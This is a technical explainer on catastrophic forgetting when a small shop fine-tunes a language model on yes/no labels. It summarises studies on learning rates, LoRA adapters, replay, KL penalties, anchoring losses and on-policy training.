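Palit and colleagues worked out how new training could hide old facts without erasing them. Inside the model, each prompt produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last layer turns that into a score for every possible next token. A training step on one prompt also moves the hidden states of similar prompts. If the new examples all push in the same direction, the old hidden states move together:

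movement of an old hidden state ≈ −η × α × (average gradient of the new examples)

Here η is the learning rate and α measures how much the old and new prompts have in common. If every old hidden state moves by about the same amount in the same direction, each possible answer's score changes by about the same amount for every old question.

Suppose the model scores "Paris" 5, "Rome" 3 and "no" 1 when someone asks for the capital of France. Training on many "no" labels might add 6 to the score of "no" and leave the other two scores unchanged. The model would then answer "no", which now scores 7, but it would still rank Paris above Rome. This resembles moving the threshold in a judgement task, which changes the verdicts without changing the ranking.

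Each new example also moves every old hidden state slightly, in a way that differs from state to state. These smaller movements build up slowly and scramble the ranking itself, so Palit and colleagues treat them as the true loss. When they subtracted the shared part of the change from the answer scores in a small model trained on invented people, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained.

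They then tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pre-trained model, by training it on new facts and tracking its recall of old ones, which dropped. Subtracting the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also removed some of the new learning, but it did more than reverse the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited model had at the point in training when it knew as many new ones.

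When the new facts were arbitrary, such as which company an invented person worked for, the model recovered the old facts as training continued, without any edit. The old facts stayed hidden when the subject of a new fact gave a clue to the answer, as a product's type hints at its maker. In that case, the shared change still helped the model with the new facts, so training did not reverse it.

The shop's labels are more like the second case. Its prompts share a template, every answer is one of two words, and the content of a reply helps to predict the verdict. By analogy, any general answers that its training hides would probably stay hidden however long the training went on. But a question about France has much less in common with the shop's prompts than one invented biography has with another, so the shared movement should be smaller. This reasoning extends a study of facts in small models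 to a judgement task, and nobody has tested whether it holds there.

### Repairing a tuned model

The hate-speech adapter is a harder test of whether abilities survive, because it left the model unable to solve any of the mathematics or programming problems. Tang and colleagues tried to repair such models without changing their weights. They attached a small side network that takes the tuned model's hidden states from partway through as input and adds a correction just before the model produces its next word. A gate reduces the correction when the prompt seems to belong to the trained task, so the model keeps its new skill.

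To repair each damaged model, a second network generated the weights for a side network, without new training for each one. It used measurements of how training had changed the damaged model's hidden states on 150 general prompts. The second network had learned from models trained on nine other tasks and had never encountered the damaged model's task.

The scores below are for two of the damaged Qwen models and for the Llama-3.1-8B models trained on the same data:

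| Model and training task | Test | Before training | After training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, hate speech | MATH | 39.3 | 0.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen, hate speech | HumanEval | 56.1 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen, voice assistant | MATH | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen, voice assistant | HumanEval | 56.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Llama, hate speech | MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama, hate speech | HumanEval | 36.6 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
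| Llama, voice assistant | MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Llama, voice assistant | HumanEval | 36.6 | 12.2 | 20.7 |

The repair restored most of the Qwen models' mathematical ability, but much less of the Llama models'. The Qwen results don't prove that the ability was there all along, because the repair system had trained on thousands of labelled mathematics and programming problems. Some repaired models beat the original, so the repair must have added something as well as restoring what was there. On a school science test, for example, the model trained on contract clauses scored 65.4 after repair, compared with 51.4 for the original.

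Still, the side network has only about 0.13 per cent as many weights as the model. That seems too small to solve competition mathematics by itself, so it very likely relied on what the damaged model could still do. The weaker Llama results could mean that Llama had lost more of the ability, or just that the repair worked less well on it.

### Checking what the shop's model still knows

The shop can look for hidden answers with far simpler tools. It could collect 100 general questions that the model answered correctly before tuning, put them to the tuned model and read the answers that are now wrong. If the tuned model replies "no" when asked for the capital of France, it is attempting the wrong task, which is less worrying than a fluent answer that names Rome.

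For each wrong answer, the shop can then add two solved examples to the prompt, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the right answer and a few plausible wrong ones. If the model now answers correctly, or ranks the right answer first, the knowledge is probably intact. If both checks fail, the model may have lost the knowledge, but the failures don't prove it.

With LoRA, the shop can get the old abilities back by switching the adapter off, but after full fine-tuning it needs a saved copy of the original model. Whether knowledge is lost or only hidden matters most to someone who wants one model to do both jobs, though a customer who asks about France and gets "no" is badly served either way.

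## How step size, repetition and adapters set the amount of forgetting

Training on 64 tagged sentences ruined one model's general abilities, while training on 42,000 one-word labels did no measurable harm to another. Examples affect a model only by changing its weights, and the amount of change depends on the size of each training step, the number of steps and which weights the training can alter. The shop can't easily get more labels, but it can choose all three of these.

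### Counting the steps

With a batch size of 16, two epochs over the shop's 300 replies take about 38 steps, and 20 epochs take 375.

Most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight. A weight then usually moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so the rate times the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far it can travel:

| Learning rate | 38 steps | 375 steps |
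|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (10 millionths, or 1e-5 in most software) | 0.00038 | 0.00375 |
| 0.0001 (100 millionths, or 1e-4) | 0.0038 | 0.0375 |

With the same 300 labels, the largest limit on how far a weight can move is about a hundred times the smallest. Weights usually move less than the limit, because different batches can push a weight in opposite directions and most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end.

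The weights can move at most about as far in twenty epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5 as in two epochs at 1e-4. The evidence suggests that many small steps cause less forgetting than a few large ones, so distance is probably not the only factor.

### Similar gains, very different losses

Joshi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on a third task besides the chemistry and bar-exam questions, using 4,046 examples of choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs. For each task, they tried seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. They trained each of the 21 combinations for two epochs with three random seeds, then tested the same nine groups of earlier abilities.

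Two settings for the tool task show how much the choice can matter. This comparison uses six of the earlier abilities:

| Test | Before training | Rate 50 millionths, batch 64 | Rate 10 millionths, batch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (the new task) | 41.2 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 40.1 | 69.9 |
| Programming | 64.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| Common misconceptions | 47.9 | 36.1 | 45.7 |
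| Everyday situations | 62.0 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| General knowledge | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 71.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| Average of the six earlier abilities | 65.0 | 54.3 | 63.5 |

With the lower learning rate, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than with the higher rate, but 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities. The tool test has only 97 cases, so 1.03 points is a single case. Someone who looked only at the tool score would have picked the higher rate and lost nearly half the model's ability to follow instructions.

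The run with the lower learning rate learned so much partly because its smaller batches gave it more steps, about 506 compared with 126. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives an upper limit on how far the weights could have moved, which is 0.0051 for the lower rate and 0.0063 for the higher one. The lower-rate run could have moved its weights four-fifths as far as the other run, but it lost only 1.4 points on the earlier abilities, compared with 10.7. Total distance can't easily explain a difference that large, so step size probably has a separate effect.

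Joshi and colleagues also repeated experiments in which other researchers had found severe forgetting in Llama models. They compared the original kind of setting, with batches of 128 and a rate of 50 or 100 millionths, with smaller batches and rates of 5 to 20 millionths. Each cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests:

| Model and new task | Higher rate | Lower rate |
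|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 |

The lower learning rates gave better results on both measures when the new task was general knowledge. When the new task was instruction following, they reduced the gain by 4.4 and 1.6 points but avoided most of the forgetting.

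### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Developers usually keep whichever settings score best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose a joint score instead:

joint score = gain on the new task + change in the average score on earlier abilities

On the chemistry task, the setting with the best joint score gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, for a net gain of 33.2. The setting with the best chemistry score gained 2.2 points more but also lost 7.1 more, for a net gain of 28.3. On each of the other two tasks, the same setting had both the best joint score and the best task score.

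A serious loss in one group of abilities can be hard to see in the joint score, which averages nine groups. If the score for refusing harmful requests drops 18 points, the average drops only 2. A shop that cared about refusals could give them more weight or set a separate limit on how far that score may drop.

Joshi and colleagues also tried a limit on the average loss. With at most 2 points of forgetting, the best gain on chemistry was still 34.6 points, and the best gain on tool use fell from 28.5 to 25.1. On the bar exam it fell from 23.3 to 7.3, so a low learning rate doesn't always come cheap. (Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers, did better on the bar exam when the limit was 3 points.)

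Trying all 21 settings takes a lot of compute, so the paper describes a shorter search. It starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate, 0.00003. If the model loses more than 2 points on its earlier abilities, the next run uses a lower rate; otherwise it uses a higher one. Three runs are enough to choose among the seven rates this way. A fourth run tries the best rate with the next batch size, and the search continues only if the joint score improves.

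In the full results, these four settings included the best of the 21 for chemistry and tool use. For the bar exam, the search chose a setting with a joint score 2.72 points below the best. Joshi and colleagues tested the search on the same tasks that had suggested it, so it could do worse on a new task. They also found that three groups of tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) led to the same choices as all nine, so each setting needs less testing.

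In their experiments, neither the loss on the new task nor any of several measures of how far the weights had moved differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. The shop therefore can't rely on a healthy-looking training curve and has to test the earlier abilities directly, which takes more work than monitoring the training run.

### Why the safe rate differs between studies

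Bohnet and colleagues seem to contradict all this. When they lowered the learning rate in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, their model stopped learning to tag words before they found a good compromise. The two studies hardly overlap, though:

| | Joshi and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| New tasks | chemistry, tool use, law | tagging words by grammatical class |
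| Training examples | 1,501 to 4,046 | mostly 16 to 256 |
| Batch size | 16 to 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate for full fine-tuning, in millionths | 5 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Runs behind each result | three seeds | one representative run |

The ranges meet only at 100 millionths, a rate that caused catastrophic forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B but was too low for Gemma to learn tagging. Bohnet and colleagues tried nothing between 100 and 500 millionths, so they could have missed a rate that worked. They suggest, based on their results at the lowest rate, that some settings may allow learning without catastrophic forgetting.

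The lowest-rate run may also have needed more steps. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained very small models on English and then on Spanish. At low rates, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss on Spanish was inversely proportional to the learning rate. By that rule, a run at 100 millionths needs ten times as many steps as a run at 1,000 millionths.

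Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, show that even very low learning rates can be too high. They trained three models with 3 or 4 billion weights on 10,100 medical calculations with worked solutions. Raising the rate from 1 to 5 millionths improved the average score on the medical task from 53.4 to 55.8 per cent, but cut the average score on general tests from 69.2 to 38.1. Five millionths was the lowest rate Joshi and colleagues tried, yet some of their models lost very little at several times that rate.

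For BERT, a much smaller and older model, *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) found that avoiding forgetting required a learning rate as low as 2e-5. None of these rates is safe in general, because the models, targets, batch sizes and numbers of steps all differ. A published rate is only a starting point for the shop's own search.

### Why larger steps do more damage

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models with a billion weights each on conversations, using a range of learning rates. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six general tests, so they did not forget more simply because they fit the new data more closely.

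They also found that higher learning rates rotated the model's hidden states more at the same training loss. To find out why, they measured loss and rotation partway along individual steps in the first 100 steps of training. Within each step, the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, while the rotation grew at a roughly steady pace.

Suppose that a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the hidden states by 1 unit. A step twice as long rotates them by 2 units but lowers the loss by only 0.16. To lower the loss by 0.80, the model needs eight short steps, with 8 units of rotation, or five long ones, with 10. The longer steps get there sooner but disturb the model more. (This assumes that the rotations add up instead of partly cancelling.)

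Most of the difference in rotation appeared early in training. Joshi and colleagues also saw catastrophic forgetting begin early, and concluded that training for fewer epochs wouldn't prevent it. The shop's 38-step run would end well within the first 100 steps, so a short run doesn't protect against a high learning rate.

Some pre-trained models forget more than others in later training. Rofin and colleagues link this to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. They argue that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, as developers usually do, leaves a sharper model that forgets more. Marek and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate in pre-training reduced later forgetting. The shop can't change how a model was pre-trained, but differences like these could make the same fine-tuning rate safe for one model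 and harmful for another of the same size.

Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on forgetting that separates the effect of step size from the effect of learning itself:

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the limit stays above zero however small the steps are. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding that once the learning rate was low enough, lowering it further required more steps without reducing forgetting.

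The same analysis is encouraging for one-word labels. Lin and colleagues find that the largest safe step is proportional to

allowed forgetting / √s

where s is the average number of tokens per target that the model considers very unlikely. If a written explanation contains 16 such tokens and a label contains one, the label allows steps four times as long. Their experiments point the same way. On 49,000 product-search cases, a rate of 5 millionths gave about as good a balance as 1 millionth when the target was only the label, but not when it included reasoning. If the shop adds explanations to its labels, it should probably lower the learning rate as well.

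### A learning rate that follows the loss

A fixed low rate stays low even after the riskiest part of training is over. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH that starts with small steps and lengthens them as the loss falls. They prove that the forgetting caused by one step is at most

C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

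where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The square root comes from a limit on the gradient, which can grow no faster than the square root of the loss. When the learning rate is small, the first term dominates, so FINCH keeps that term constant by setting

η = κ / √L

where κ controls how much change each step may cause. The limit on total forgetting is then proportional to κ times the number of steps, so 20 epochs would have ten times the limit of two.

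In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 50 millionths. Suppose the shop sets the numerator to 10 millionths. A model that splits its probability evenly between yes and no has a loss of 0.69, which gives a rate of about 12 millionths. The rate reaches the cap once the loss falls to 0.04.

Prashant and colleagues tested this by teaching models about 3,600 questions and answers on invented authors. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average change on four general tests:

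| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full fine-tuning at a low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Summed over two models and three tasks, forgetting was 93 per cent lower with FINCH than with ordinary fine-tuning. But Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary fine-tuning by new-task score alone, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. Choosing them by the joint score might have made the difference much smaller.

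They chose the low rate for retention, taking the highest rate that lost less than 2 points on validation tests. On Qwen3-4B, this lowered accuracy on the new facts by 17.7 points. Joshi and colleagues found a similar result on the bar exam, where a 2-point limit reduced the gain by 16 points. A low fixed rate seems to work less well when the model has a lot of unfamiliar material to learn. The shop probably isn't in that situation unless its staff member has many house rules.

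FINCH also harmed the model's reliability less than ordinary fine-tuning did. It lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on common misconceptions by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods made the model's stated confidence less accurate. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, rose by 9.1 points with FINCH and by 14.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore score well on general tests even when its stated confidence has become less trustworthy.

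Limiting the size of the gradient didn't work nearly as well. Tightening the limit a hundredfold reduced Qwen3-4B's average drop on general tests only from 9.6 to 8.3 points, and much tighter limits mostly stopped the model from learning. AdamW may explain the small effect, because it rescales the gradients afterwards and undoes much of the reduction. The proof also doesn't cover these experiments, because it assumes plain gradient descent and they used AdamW.

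FINCH would carry another risk for the shop. Over 20 passes through 300 labels, the model could reach a very low training loss just by memorising the answers. The schedule would then raise the learning rate to its cap when there was little left worth learning. Prashant and colleagues trained on larger sets and for fewer epochs, so their results don't address this. The shop could limit the risk by stopping when the loss on held-back replies starts to rise.

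### What an adapter restricts

LoRA limits which changes training can make. Its low-rank addition to a weight matrix W is usually written BA, so for an input x the result is

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

Ax is a list of r numbers, where r is the rank. A rank-4 adapter therefore reduces each input to four numbers, and its output depends only on those. If all four are zero for an old prompt, the matrix processes that prompt exactly as it did before. Full fine-tuning does not restrict the change to a matrix in this way.

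But the rank limits the direction of the change, not its size. Doubling B doubles the adapter's effect on every prompt that gives a non-zero measurement, so a high learning rate or a long run can still do serious damage. Bohnet and colleagues also describe a 2024 analysis by Shuttleworth and colleagues, which found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights. These can overpower the model's general representations and cause forgetting.

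The usual view, summed up in the title of Biderman and colleagues' *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), is that full fine-tuning can reach a higher score on the new task, while LoRA keeps more of the old abilities. Some newer comparisons agree. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested both methods by training BERT on a series of judgement tasks, such as whether two sentences mean the same. Over five runs, full fine-tuning on later tasks lowered accuracy on earlier ones by 19.9 points on average, and LoRA lowered it by 0.6. The fully tuned models still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5 per cent compared with 59.5, because the LoRA models had learned less in the first place.

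*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After full fine-tuning on medical exam questions, a model's score on school mathematics fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent. With LoRA it fell only to 90.2, and the medical score was 2 points lower than with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on another task left the mathematics score at 94.2.

Other results are less favourable to LoRA. In the experiment with invented authors, it prevented less than half of the forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text and found that LoRA both learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

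LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate can be misleading. Bohnet and colleagues trained LoRA at five times their highest rate for full fine-tuning. Prashant and colleagues tried LoRA rates from 200 millionths upwards, while their highest rate for the other methods was 100 millionths. Lin and colleagues list LoRA results under rates of 1 and 5 millionths, with scores of 18 and 27 per cent on the medical task. If LoRA was trained at those rates, they were very likely too low. A fairer test would tune each method separately for gain and retention, which Joshi and colleagues leave for future work.

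Rank seems to affect how quickly an adapter trains more than the accuracy it reaches. In one tagging experiment, adapters of rank 4 and 16 reached peak accuracies of 82.5 and 83.3 per cent within 800 steps. An adapter of rank 1 reached 83.4 per cent but took 3,000 steps. The shop therefore has little reason to choose a large adapter just because its task seems hard.

### Starting settings for 300 replies

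Only Bohnet and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tens to hundreds of examples. LoRA learned too little from 16 of their tagged sentences and began to forget with 512. The shop's 300 replies fall between those sizes. The comparison covered one model and one task, so it can't establish those limits for yes/no labels, but it makes LoRA the better first choice for someone who wants to keep the model's other abilities.

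A learning rate of 100 millionths is a reasonable start. Martin and Roger started there and found no measurable loss. Tang and colleagues trained their hate-speech model at three times that rate, and it was damaged. The shop can then follow the search rule and try 30 millionths if the model loses more than 2 points on general tests, or 200 millionths if it loses less.

To choose the number of epochs, the shop can hold the rate constant after a short warm-up and save a copy of the adapter after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 epochs. One run then shows how the verdicts and the general abilities change between about 19 and 375 steps. A lower rate will probably need more epochs, and ten epochs at 30 millionths can move the weights at most about as far as three at 100 millionths. The shop therefore can't tell from the number of epochs alone whether the model has trained for too long. Similarly, in Palit and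 colleagues' experiments on hidden facts, the collapse ended when the model had learned the new facts, not after a set number of steps.

The shop can measure forgetting much more precisely than improvement. Public tests supply thousands of general questions with known answers, but the shop might have only 60 held-back replies for measuring improvement. At 80 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent interval on 60 replies is about ±10 points, so most differences between reasonable settings will be noise. If two settings differ by only two or three replies, the shop should choose the one that causes less forgetting.

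## Training data and penalties that protect other abilities

The shop's 300 labels don't cover translating French or refusing harmful requests, so the ordinary training loss doesn't rise if the model gets worse at either. Careful training settings reduce the damage only indirectly. The shop could also protect these abilities directly, by adding other text to the training data or by penalising changes in the model's probabilities. This matters most if one model has to do several jobs at once, because otherwise the shop can switch off its LoRA adapter for other jobs.

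### Replay without the original training data

Replay mixes older or general text into the new training set. The shop doesn't have the text that the developer used, but Marek and colleagues show that the model can write a substitute. They add a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ · loss on the replayed text

The number λ sets how much the replayed text counts. The loss on that text can be the ordinary one, which raises the probability of each token, or a KL penalty, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the original model. If the original model wrote the text, both losses push the model in the same direction on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which token the original model sampled.

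Marek and colleagues first trained a tiny model (two million weights) on four small tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before training on each new one, and included those examples in the training, it forgot nothing.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It wrote the start of a medical paper, a text on the origins of the Cinderella story and some Python code, all of which resemble pre-training text. A KL penalty on this text almost completely prevented forgetting, and so did a KL penalty on the public pre-training text of another model, OLMo 3. Training on the OLMo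 text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

The shop could use this method because it needs only the model. With LoRA, switching the adapter off gives the original model's probabilities, so the shop doesn't need to keep a second copy in memory. The main extra work is generating the text and running the model on it during training. Replay may also allow a higher learning rate. In small models trained on English and then Spanish, it prevented much of the forgetting that high rates normally cause, so the models could be trained at those rates in less time.

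However, the Verilog experiment measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests, which can miss damage to written answers. Text that looks like web pages also gives the model little practice at refusing harmful requests or writing to customers. The shop would do better to collect a few hundred varied requests, including some that the model should refuse, and replay the original model's answers to them.

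### Room for new information

Replay has a limit in models with little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues estimate that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained a model with six million weights on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, which nearly filled it. Even with a KL penalty, this model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight had enough capacity for both. Some current models are trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit could matter in practice.

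Limited capacity is very unlikely to matter for 300 labels, which contain at most 300 bits and would fit in 75 to 150 weights at an estimated 2 to 4 bits per weight. Even the 64 tagged sentences that ruined Gemma's factual answers contain only about 5,000 bits of labels, if they average 20 words each. Joshi and colleagues also found catastrophic forgetting in a model with 14 billion weights, and again avoided it by changing the settings. A model trained on a small set probably forgets because the training disturbs weights that didn't need to change.

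### Three thousand labels and 800 million tokens

General text can also outweigh the labels in training. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 one-token labels for spotting dangerous AI agents and on 200,000 general instructions. The answers to the instructions averaged 4,000 tokens, so the models trained on about 800 million tokens of general answers and 3,000 tokens of labels.

The usual loss is an average over all the trained tokens in a batch. In a batch of 64 labels, each label has one sixty-fourth of the weight. If the two datasets are shuffled together, a batch of 64 has about one label and 63 answers, roughly 252,000 tokens in total, so the label has about one four-thousandth of its previous weight. Shuffling weakened the trained judgement in all three model sizes.

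Martin and Roger got much better results by training on all the labels first and then on the instructions. After the second stage, the model's judgement was still about as good as after training on labels alone. The model with 235 billion weights kept its judgement much better than the one with 8 billion. In the smaller model, shuffling the labels and instructions together also worked if they multiplied the loss on the labels by 125.

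They had replaced the answers in the public instruction dataset with ones from the Qwen model they were about to train. Otherwise, the second stage would also have taught the model a new writing style. This makes the second stage a kind of replay, in which training on the original model's answers moves the tuned model back towards its old behaviour on general requests.

The same proportions would give the shop 20,000 general instructions and 80 million tokens, which is a lot of text to offset training on 300 words of labels. A smaller set might be enough, but Martin and Roger don't test one this small. Even if the shop used only 300 general answers of 200 tokens each, the labels would be just 0.5 per cent of the trained tokens. To give the labels more weight, the shop could multiply the loss on each one by 200, or average the two losses separately and add them. Most of Marek and colleagues'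 experiments take the second approach, with one batch of new data and one of replayed text at each step, so the length of the replayed text doesn't dilute the new task.

### Penalties on the verdict itself

A penalty can also apply to the training answers, which requires no extra text. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, show that adding a KL penalty to the ordinary loss amounts to softening the label:

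target = γ · label + (1 − γ) · original model's probabilities

If the label has a weight of 1 and the penalty a weight of λ, then γ = 1 / (1 + λ). For the reply about the lamp, the label is "no" and the original model gave "yes" a probability of 0.88. With λ = 1, the target for "no" is only 0.56, compared with 1 from the label alone. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.92. The penalty lowers the target most where the original model was confidently wrong, which is where the shop most wants the model to change.

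Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, when they added this kind of penalty while training Qwen2.5-3B on recent news. With λ = 0.1 the model learned about as much as with ordinary training, but with λ = 0.3 or more it learned substantially less.

### Li and Wagle's anchors

In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle avoid this conflict by leaving the choice between the permitted answers out of the penalty. Their model sees a numbered list of options and completes a fixed opening with the number of its choice. The decision loss is

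decision loss = −log (probability of the correct option / total probability of all the options)

This loss compares only the permitted answers. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes", 0.3 to "no" and 0.1 to everything else, and the label is "no". The loss is then −log(0.3 / 0.9), or 1.10. The ordinary loss would be −log 0.3, or 1.20, and would also train the model to move the remaining 0.1 to "no".

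Li and Wagle then add three KL penalties, which they call anchors. The first keeps the total probability of the permitted answers close to its original value, which is 0.9 in this example. The second preserves the relative probabilities of the words that aren't permitted. The third preserves the model's predictions at the start of its reply and just after its answer. Training could therefore change the probabilities to 0.05 for "yes" and 0.85 for "no" without incurring either of the first two penalties.

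The method needs only the original model and the labelled cases. Li and Wagle save the original model's probabilities before training, keeping only the 64 most likely tokens at each position, so they don't need a second model in memory. Checking the incorrect options makes training about 2.25 times slower. With only two one-word answers, there would be fewer positions to check, so the shop's training would probably slow down less.

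They tested the anchors by training Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-0.6B for one epoch on 12,000 cases, 1,000 from each of twelve datasets. The first number in each cell is accuracy on JevBench, a benchmark of 231 decisions. The second is how many answers had extra text when the model wrote freely. For the 4B model, this means any text after the answer, and for the 0.6B model, it means running on to the 32-token limit.

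| Model and method | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | No anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, full fine-tuning | 80.1% / 0 | 79.7% / 0 | 79.7% / 1 | 79.7% / 69 |
| 4B, LoRA | 84.0% / 0 | 82.7% / 0 | 79.2% / 2 | 82.3% / 9 |
| 0.6B, full fine-tuning | 58.0% / 1 | 58.4% / 6 | 57.1% / 26 | 59.3% / 176 |
| 0.6B, LoRA | 58.0% / 1 | 58.9% / 1 | 61.0% / 4 | 59.7% / 108 |

The 4B model scored 81.4 per cent before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with anchors lowered that score slightly, and LoRA raised it slightly. The LoRA model correctly answered 13 questions that the original model had missed, but missed 7 that the original had answered correctly. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning is stronger, since LoRA was right on 10 questions that full fine-tuning missed and wrong on only 1 that it answered correctly.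 Each result comes from one seed.

The anchors had little effect on accuracy but prevented the extra text, and even a weak anchor prevented most of it. In the smaller model, training without anchors also damaged ordinary conversation, with 20 of 560 chat replies newly failing to end after full fine-tuning and 38 after LoRA. The average score on general tests didn't reflect these problems, and after full fine-tuning without anchors it was a point higher than before training. The small model therefore still needed anchors with LoRA, while the 4B model's chat replies ended about as reliably with or without them.

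Some of the extra text may be a side effect of the decision loss, which doesn't train the model on what to do after its answer. Ordinary training files usually include the marker that ends a reply, so the model learns to stop. The ablation uses the decision loss throughout, so it can't show how much the anchors would add to ordinary training. A shop that reads only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" wouldn't see the extra text.

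### A loss that the anchors missed

The anchors did not prevent a narrow training set from lowering the model's accuracy on JevBench. Li and Wagle set λ to 1 and trained the 4B model on 95,461 cases, about half of which were questions about what a user wanted. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on a separate test of bank customers' requests but fell by 6.5 points on JevBench. The average on the general tests didn't change.

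The training set had no yes/no questions, and the model developed a bias towards "yes". On 74 such questions in JevBench, it answered "yes" 49 times, up from 36 before training, although "yes" was correct for only 35. It also avoided options such as "none of these", which were correct in only 250 of the training cases. After 100 steps on 3,000 of those cases, the model already answered "yes" to 55 of the yes/no questions, though the drop in its overall accuracy by then could have been due to chance.

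The anchors apply only to the prompts in the training set and don't constrain which option the model prefers, so they couldn't stop it from learning a bad habit and applying it to other decisions. Changing the data worked better. With 1,000 cases from each of nine datasets, including questions with balanced true, false and unknown answers, the model again scored 81.4 per cent on JevBench and kept 6.9 points of its gain on the bank test.

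All these training sets had at least 3,000 cases, so the results may not hold for 300. Still, the shop could easily make its data more varied by adding some different yes/no questions with balanced answers. If 80 per cent of its labels are "yes", an anchor won't stop the model from learning to say yes too often.

### Training on the model's own answers

A more ambitious approach is to replace the training answers with on-policy data, which is text the model produces during its own training. The most common way to use such data is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

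In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with both RL and SFT, under dozens of settings. At the same level of success on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task's prompts, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

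To find out why, they used a small network that classified images of digits as even or odd. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Suppose the network originally gives such an image a 50 per cent chance of being a 4, a 20 per cent chance of being an 8, and a 30 per cent chance of being odd. The smallest correction removes the odd digits and rescales the probabilities of 4 and 8 to 71 and 29 per cent. The KL divergence between the new and original probabilities is then 0.36 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Training the network to always answer "8" for this image would be just as correct, but the KL divergence would be 1.61 nats.

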